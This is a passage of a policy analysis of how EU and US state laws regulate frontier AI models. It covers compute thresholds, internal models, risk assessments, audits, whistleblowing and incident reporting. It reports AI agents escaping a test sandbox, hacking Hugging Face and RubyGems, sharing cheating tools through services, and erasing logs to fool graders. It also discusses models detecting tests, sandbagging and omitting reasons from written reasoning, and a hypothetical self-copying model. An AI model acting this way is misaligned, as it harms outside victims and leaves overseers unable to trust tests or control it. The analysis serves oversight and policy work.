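The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice were concerned instead that a threshold of 10^25 will cover too many models. As chips improve and companies buy more of them, more developers each year can cross a fixed threshold with models that are well behind the leading ones.

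David Sacks, formerly an AI adviser to President Trump, objects on similar grounds to a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic wrote. The draft treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that it will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argues that the costs would weigh on smaller developers and could help their better-funded competitors. The same article contrasts the proposed threshold with roughly 10^27 operations for leading models. Anthropic's figures weaken that comparison, since some of the models that advanced the frontier took less than a tenth of 10^27 operations.

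These worries can both be right, because cheaper computing pushes ordinary models over a fixed compute threshold while better algorithms allow models with dangerous abilities to stay under it. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the dangerous models but also more of the ordinary ones.

A revenue test can ease that trade-off. According to McCandlish, Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving, although a company of Anthropic's size can afford compliance more easily than a start-up that has just passed $500 million in revenue.

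### Models that never leave the company

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that put such models on the European market. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before that point. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On a literal reading, a company could run its most powerful model privately for years without these duties applying to it.

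The same recital also supports a wider reading, because under it models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. LawAI reports that some legal authors take an intermediate view, in which a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, but the authorities can enforce the rules only after its launch. This view fits the Commission's guidelines, which treat the first large training run as the start of a model's lifecycle.

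The intermediate view does not cover a model that the company never plans to sell, such as the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face breach. LawAI calls the Act's application to internal models uncertain. It suggests extending incident reporting to any internal model with a foreseeable and substantial impact in the EU, but doubts that the present Act goes that far. The wider reading serves the Act's purpose better, since a model can escape without being for sale. But a company contesting a fine could rely on the exclusion in Article 2, and a recital cannot override an article.

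SB 53 avoids most of this dispute because it applies from training onwards. A large developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews risks before using a frontier model extensively in-house, secures unreleased weights, and handles a model that circumvents oversight during internal use. The state also receives regular summaries of the developer's internal-use assessments.

The public learns much less. A company must publish the release report only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Giving outside evaluators access for testing doesn't count. The summaries sent to the state are exempt from California's public records law. A company could therefore comply with SB 53 without publicly disclosing that a particular internal model exists.

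SB 53 is also unclear about unfinished models. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run that it intends to take past 10^26 operations. But the law defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with that much computing, so a company could argue that a model halfway through its run doesn't yet qualify, even though it may already be able to write code and use a network.

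### Open weights and modified copies

SB 53 makes no exception for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for copying and modification. The EU Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the models have systemic risk.

Responsibility is harder to assign once somebody else changes the model. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a person who modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes its provider, with duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. Training a model to ignore its safety rules takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would normally stay below the threshold.

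California's law can be read two ways when one developer builds on another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and trains it further with 2 × 10^25 of its own. The definition of frontier model suggests that the original training counts, and if it does, the total is enough to make the result a frontier model. But the definition of frontier developer refers to computing that "the person has used", and the start-up used less than a fifth of the total. If a court took those words literally, the start-up would have made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

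An exact copy is simpler, because it has the same training compute as the original. Suppose the quiet copy's developer used 8 × 10^25 operations to train it. SB 53's duties for frontier models would not apply to it, even if the same company had trained larger models. The model would be above the EU's threshold, though the dispute over internal models would remain. If the copy then trained itself further on the rented server, the added compute might not count toward California's total, which includes compute for modifications that "the developer applies".

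### What could replace the compute line

When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the result. A compute threshold gives companies advance notice, because they budget for chips before training starts. It is hard for outsiders to check while companies keep their compute figures secret.

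In June 2025, a group of experts convened by California's governor proposed combining several measures to decide which models the law should cover, including a model's test scores, number of commercial users and level of risk, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. Counting users would catch a flawed model that many businesses depend on, but would miss a model used only inside the company that developed it, because it has no customers.

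Test scores reflect capability more directly, but which models a limit catches depends on the measure used. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits using pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, alongside other measurements. Kaplan objects that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds later. In the figures ITHome reports from his article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on an index of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. A limit based on loss alone, set between 0.876 and 0.902, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

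Kaplan would rather combine capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors inside the companies, and measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. He offers these as ways for companies to pace themselves, but lawmakers could also use them to decide which models a statute covers. However, a company learns the result of a capability test only after it has trained the model, and a model that hides its abilities could escape coverage. A low compute threshold could reduce the first problem, because companies would know in advance which models they must test. The heavier duties would then depend on the results.

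Research speed is harder to measure. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence allowed several interpretations. Anthropic then removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A law that relied on this measure would need inspectors with a legal right of access, and they might still disagree about how fast research was moving.

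Another fix is to let officials change the threshold. The European Commission can already change the EU's without new legislation, and South Korea sets its compute threshold by decree. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. The department's first report is due by 1 January 2027. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would have to fall by 90% every 15 months. California would struggle to make changes that quickly through a yearly report followed by a bill.

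LawAI would instead apply California's incident-reporting duty at the level of the developer. A company that qualified as a frontier developer would have to report incidents involving any of its general-purpose models, whether released, internal or still in training. This would close the gap shown by Anthropic's figures, and nobody would need to know how much compute went into the model that misbehaved. It would not cover a company that had kept every model below 10^26 operations, so the definition of frontier developer would need an alternative criterion, such as spending on AI research.

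In November 2026, California's government recommended going beyond incident reports and requiring major developers to meet state standards throughout training, development and deployment, UA.News reports in *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The standards would then cover internal models before anyone decided whether to release them. The podcast host Rob Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the recommendations are not law and that the legislature, which would have to enact them, returns on 7 December.

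Rules for major developers would still not cover a small group that downloads an open-weight model and trains it to copy itself. The group might have no revenue and need very little computing power, so a law meant to cover it would have to depend on what the modified model can do.

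## Duties to assess risk, and the problem of hidden behaviour

Once a law covers a model, its developer must look for dangers in it. The developer tests the model, decides whether the results are acceptable and reports to the authorities. The EU and the American states do little of this work themselves, so a model that misleads its developer can also mislead the regulator.

### The assessment under the EU's Code

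Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce the risks and keep the models secure. The article gives few details, but the Code of Practice gives more for companies that sign it.

A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how it will assess and reduce risks. Under the European Commission's published text, the company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It must then give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days.

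The company must also estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. If the company has defined a risk level for models that can automate AI research, this estimate would give the AI Office some warning of a step towards superintelligence.

Before releasing a model, the company carries out a full assessment:

1. It identifies the risks, always including the four that the Code specifies, and writes scenarios for how each could come about.
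2. It analyses each risk by testing the model, studying research and past incidents, and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the results with its own criteria to decide whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might not work.
4. If the risks are too high, it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

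For self-replication, the most concrete safeguards are in the Code's security appendix. A developer has to keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, and set up alerts for any copying of those weights to devices it doesn't manage. It should also run models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to reduce the risk that a model takes its own weights. The Code lists AI models as possible "insider threats", along with disgruntled employees. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

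These security rules don't apply to a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model, but it makes less sense for self-replication, because an escaped copy can do damage even if a better model is freely available.

The company reports its conclusions to the AI Office in a Model Report, normally by the day of release. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and what would make that conclusion wrong. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can see more than a score. For its most capable models on the market, the company updates the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it is about to release a replacement.

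After release, the company must keep monitoring the model and give outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, a version with the fewest safeguards, and any reasoning that these versions write out before they answer.

The Code is less demanding before release. While a model is in development, the company can use lighter tests at points it chooses, and these tests don't have to meet the Code's quality standards. A full assessment is required only if the results give a reason for one or the company prepares to sell the model. A company could therefore run a model internally for a long time with only quick automated checks. The Hugging Face breach happened at this stage.

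### California's published frameworks

SB 53 gives the company more discretion. According to the text in AGORA, a large developer's published framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including models that circumvent oversight and the unauthorised transfer of unreleased weights "by internal or external parties".

The law sets no minimum for either subject. It doesn't require a register of copies or an alert when somebody moves the weights, so a company could comply by following a short list of access controls. The law also leaves unclear whether an AI model counts as an "internal party". The Code avoids this doubt by naming models explicitly.

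Under SB 53, a company that has published its framework must follow it or risk a penalty. This gives a voluntary promise legal force, but it also gives lawyers a reason to keep promises vague. It is harder to show that a company broke a promise to "monitor" transfers of weights than a promise to investigate every alert within an hour. The company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would allow a change like Anthropic's decision to drop autonomous replication from its safety thresholds on those terms.

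When a frontier developer releases a model, it publishes a transparency report. The information required from every developer is mostly about the product, such as its release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They don't have to explain how the tests worked or provide samples. If a report gives a low score for self-replication, readers may be unable to tell whether the model lacked the ability or the test was poor.

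Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another "reasonable schedule". The law doesn't say how often a developer must make these assessments, so the developer's own framework has to. The Illinois General Assembly copied this duty but added that changes to the schedule should be "agreed upon by the Agency", meaning the state's emergency management agency.

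### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

All of these laws let the developer set its own limit on risk, such as a maximum probability that a model escapes, though the EU's Code restricts the choice more than the American laws do. For each of the four specified risks, a developer that signs the Code must define measurable levels based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer must then justify the limit it chooses.

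Suppose a company defines three levels for self-replication: copying within a cluster where the model already has permission, copying to badly defended machines, and copying across well-defended networks. It could decide the middle level is acceptable with good monitoring, while a competitor could decide it isn't. Both could comply with the Code if the AI Office accepted their reasons.

| Law | Who sets the acceptable level of risk | Who enforces the law | Maximum penalty |
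|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The developer, which justifies its criteria to the AI Office if it follows the Code | European Commission | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | The developer, in its framework | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The developer, in its framework | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
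| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, frameworks from 2028) | The developer, in its framework | Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

The American figures come from *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Latham & Watkins. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the European maximum would be €600 million. A $1 million penalty in California would be 0.005% of a $20 billion turnover, although the state could sue over several violations at once.

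*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. California's Attorney General has to bring a civil action to collect a penalty. The internal-use summaries that might prompt such a case are confidential, so outsiders would have trouble building one.

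### The Commission's first requests

The AI Office began using its powers within a month of receiving them. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. One set of requests dealt with security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

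The AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after their models had broken into other organisations. It had found the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The incidents happened during testing, where the Act's coverage is weakest.

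In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which cites the news outlet Rapporteur, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which directly concerns covert operation.

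If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself. It can also demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). How readily it will use these powers is uncertain. A Commission official promised companies a "constructive dialogue" in an interview for Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). In the same article, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had called for early enforcement, predicted that the first three to six months would set the tone for years. The Commission also has to contend with President Trump, who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law.

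Staffing is another limit. The AI Office was adding 38 people when enforcement began, according to the Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the safety unit alone. In an open letter that Uuk describes, several European organisations, along with researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about test results and computing power.

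### When a model behaves differently under test

A safety test samples a model's behaviour under artificial conditions, and its value depends on the model behaving much the same way elsewhere. A model that recognises the test may behave differently during it, and checking that the company reported the results honestly would not be enough to detect this.

Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

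Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) examined whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, was a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that studies deceptive AI. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they also found evidence that a model's awareness of being tested reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model spotting tests more often, and the rate in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

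Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and always behaves well in the tests it recognises. Each test run then has a 0.2% chance of exposing the problem, and 100 runs would show nothing wrong about 82% of the time, compared with 37% if the model couldn't recognise tests. The developer could lower the 82% to about 37% by running five times as many tests, but extra runs would not help if the model recognised every test.

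Developers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. This is one of the best available ways to find out why a model did something, but the written reasoning can leave out what drove the decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

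Training can make such omissions more common. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who counted only admitted shortcuts would then record a large improvement in safety. For this reason, AI safety researchers commonly advise developers not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

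None of this proves that the models intended to deceive anyone. A model that loses points for mentioning shortcuts could stop mentioning them without intending to deceive. The 2025 studies also tested models that are now old. But intent makes little difference to a risk assessment, because the developer sees a good record either way and may honestly conclude that the model is safe.

Honest mistakes of this kind are mostly lawful in California. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company misled by its model's behaviour in competent tests would probably qualify. The exception is fair to the company, but it leaves nobody legally responsible for the wrong assessment.

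### Rules on the quality of tests

The EU's Code addresses hidden behaviour more directly than any of the American laws. Its definition of deception includes a model detecting an evaluation and deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. In tests for a full assessment, signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. They must also show that results are likely to hold outside the test environment, for example by recording how it differs from real use.

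The testing team needs enough time and access to test a model properly. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks. Where appropriate, the team should be able to examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers, because that activity could reveal something the written reasoning leaves out.

The regulator can also learn from Model Reports about training that teaches a model to leave things out of its reasoning. Signatories must describe the limits of their safeguards, and the Code's example is training that makes future bad behaviour harder to identify. They must also report important changes in how well safeguards work, such as a model's reasoning becoming harder for people to read. A developer that discovered shortly before release that it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts would have good reason to report this under both requirements.

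The main weakness is the phrase "state of the art". It obliges a company to use the best methods available, but these may still miss behaviour that a model hides well. The required safety margin is meant to cover this uncertainty, but nobody knows how large to make it without knowing how much a model is concealing.

One exemption also relies on test scores that a deceptive model could distort. A company can skip outside evaluations if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant quick tests, apart from negligible differences, and a model that deliberately did badly could meet that condition. The Code sets other conditions, including that the company has no reasonable grounds to think the risk has increased, but successful concealment would make those easier to meet too.

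SB 53 contains no rules on test quality, but a developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. Better tests could therefore become normal in California if standards bodies required them. Illinois adds only that large developers must publish their summaries in a machine-readable format.

### Outside evaluators and auditors

An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to want a good result. Unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies, the Code requires independent evaluators to test a model as part of the full assessment. They must be financially and managerially independent of the company. A company can proceed without them if it searches early, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

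California requires a large developer only to describe how it uses outside parties, but some companies do more. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research and development. METR published an original and an updated review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report to reflect the update. This scrutiny is useful, but it depends on the company's cooperation, and Anthropic removed important evidence from METR's October assessment before publication.

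Illinois will be the first American state to require outside audits. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It faces a penalty if it doesn't have the audit done.

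The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe. Auditors get the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the act doesn't expressly give them access to a model or require them to test one. The company can restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on its premises. An auditor could find out that a company never ran the tests it had promised, but could find no violation if the company ran them and the model hid its abilities.

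Auditors may also be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expect few candidates at first, because traditional auditors often lack AI safety expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The state may not see everything the auditors find. The act requires the company to send officials a redacted report and lets them request access to the report "with redactions". Yet it exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public disclosure, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to obtain some.

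### Protection for employees

Employees may notice things that tests and auditors miss, such as a strange file transfer or a manager who ignores a warning. California protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer can't punish them for telling the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of SB 53. The protection applies even if the employee is mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause for their belief.

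If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the employee can also seek a court order and recover legal fees. If the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. California's SB 53 already contains this requirement, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine presents the channel as an improvement Illinois made on California's law. The firm also notes that New York's act has no whistleblower provisions.

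SB 53's definition of a covered employee leaves out many people who might see the first signs of trouble. A network engineer, for example, may have no formal responsibility for safety incidents and so fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects such an engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53. But SB 53 protects only covered employees for reporting a danger that breaks no law, and a model's hidden behaviour may well be such a danger.

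In Europe, the Code lists a ban on retaliation and yearly reminders of the company's whistleblower policy as examples of a "healthy risk culture". The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter thought existing legal protections for whistleblowers were limited and asked for a dedicated reporting channel. The AI Office has since launched a confidential whistleblower tool.

The quiet copy could pass through most of these checks. Because the test records look ordinary, the developer would report nothing unusual in its next summary to California, and the good-faith exception would probably cover the mistake. If the developer had signed the EU's Code and applied the Code's security measures to the model, the best chance of discovery would be an alert that weights were moving to an unmanaged device. If it had promised such an alert in its Californian framework but never switched it on,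 the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, provided the model was above SB 53's compute threshold. Without an alert, discovery might depend on a network engineer noticing a very large outgoing file and asking about it.

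## Reporting incidents to the authorities

When an assessment misses a danger, regulators usually depend on the developer to tell them what went wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. When OpenAI's models broke into another company in July 2026, the incident showed how much these duties leave out.

### The Hugging Face breach

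OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit a software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI turned off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. It kept the agents in a sandbox with no direct internet access, though they could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

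Some of the tasks may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, no model has solved 198 of them. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to get the answers and used the package service as a message board to exchange requests and tools. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there. From 8 July, agents used a previously unknown flaw in the same service to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have the answers.

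Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained login details and some internal data. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The number of agents is less certain, but The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* puts it in the hundreds. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* says the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

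Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI. It published its disclosure on 16 July without naming an attacker. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate strange activity in its own network, where agents had read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a security monitoring tool. OpenAI connected the two cases on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and published its own disclosure on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) described the breach as "an unprecedented cyber incident".

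OpenAI had warnings for weeks. An internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same hacking test, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the package service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The company accepts, with hindsight, that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

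The breach was a loss of control, but nothing suggests that the models self-replicated by copying their own weights. It did involve some covert behaviour, as models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide their cheating from the software grading the test. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers, and none of the attempts to alter a model's record of its actions changed the logs that graders and monitors saw.

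### Similar incidents

In an earlier incident of the same kind, on 11 May, agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, which distributes software for the Ruby programming language. Outside researchers traced the packages to OpenAI in September and the company confirmed the link, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The article also describes how OpenAI agents took over a German-language wiki and used it to exchange messages for cheating on tests. OpenAI kept the wiki incident secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face breach.

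Other companies have had similar incidents. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed its fourth case of a model hacking outside systems during testing. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems in tests, and The Brussels Times mentions reports of similar cases at the Chinese company Moonshot.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. No court has examined that figure yet. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

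The public learned of these cases from victims, outside researchers and the companies' own announcements. KQED points out that no law requires AI developers to disclose such events publicly, although California requires this of companies that suffer a data breach.

### Critical safety incidents in the American states

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents". All three define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena's LawAI article *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). The definition covers four kinds of event.

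| Kind of critical safety incident | Did the Hugging Face breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was injured |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real | No, because the harm was far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was injured |
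| A frontier model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

The first three kinds require actual harm, so a developer could lose all control of its best model and have nothing to report under them. Only the fourth could apply to the breach, and only if all its conditions are met.

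The first part is deception. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when it was unclear whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI's August report strengthens the case for reporting because it describes attempts to mislead the graders. The company could answer that grading software is not "monitoring", that the attempts failed, and that the models were very open about these plans in their written reasoning, which OpenAI's staff could read. But the definition covers techniques used "to subvert" controls and doesn't explicitly require them to work.

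KQED reads the law as excluding the breach because it happened during a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the wording better because the law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking on assigned tasks. The exclusion would apply more naturally to an April exercise that KQED describes, in which a researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape its sandbox.

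The hardest part to prove is that the incident demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that it did, because the financial harm was limited and the breach seems far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. They add that most improvements in a model's abilities also increase the potential consequences of its actions. However, the definition of catastrophic risk covers three kinds of conduct, and one of them is a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which is what happened in the breach. The law gives no baseline for measuring an increase, so careful lawyers could disagree about whether there was one.

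OpenAI could reasonably have decided that it owed California no report. The law would also have applied only if the models were above the compute threshold. The more serious problem is that the company makes this judgement privately. If it wrongly decides not to report, it risks a penalty of up to $1 million, but only if the state learns of the incident.

### Deadlines and contents

A developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent threat, the developer must inform law enforcement or another public safety authority within 24 hours, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York's deadline will be 72 hours.

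California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. This is fair to the company, which can't report something it doesn't know about, but it means a model that successfully hides its actions also delays the report.

The report can be very short. SB 53 requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. One paragraph would have been enough for the Hugging Face breach. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would actually want to know, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. OpenAI answered many of these questions in its technical report, but that report was voluntary and came about five weeks after the company's first announcement.

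Members of the public can also report incidents through a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to. A company attacked by someone else's AI model could use the portal, though it may not know who is responsible, as Hugging Face didn't at first.

The California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an anonymised yearly summary. The office can also designate federal reporting rules that are at least as strict as California's, and the legislature's text doesn't require those rules to provide for any report to California. A developer that follows designated federal rules counts as complying with the state's, so California might then learn of an incident only if federal officials passed it on.

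### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to tell the AI Office about "serious incidents" and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Article 3 defines a serious incident by its results:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
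- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition fits the duty badly because it refers to an incident or malfunction of an "AI system", while Article 55 is about models. Under the Act, a system is a working product such as a chatbot, and a model is one component of it. A developer could argue that a model misbehaving in a laboratory is not yet a system. That argument is weaker for an agent, which already combines a model with the software it needs to act. Even then, the developer could say that none of the four listed results occurred.

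The Commission reads "serious incident" more widely for general-purpose models, to include serious cybersecurity breaches such as cyberattacks and "self-exfiltration", in which a model takes its own weights out of the developer's systems. This is the closest any of these reporting rules comes to naming self-replication. But a company could challenge the Commission's reading in court, and judges would start from the list in Article 3, which mentions neither cyberattacks nor self-exfiltration.

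The Code of Practice adds deadlines for companies that sign it. They run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved.

| Rule | When the first report is due |
|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code: serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
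| EU Code: serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration | 5 days |
| EU Code: death | 10 days |
| EU Code: other serious harm | 15 days |

The Code also calls for much more information than California does. A signatory describes the chain of events, the harm, the victims, the model's role and its own response, and later adds a root cause analysis. Most of LawAI's questions about the Hugging Face breach would fit under these headings. The signatory updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final version within 60 days of resolving it.

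### One incident reported and another not

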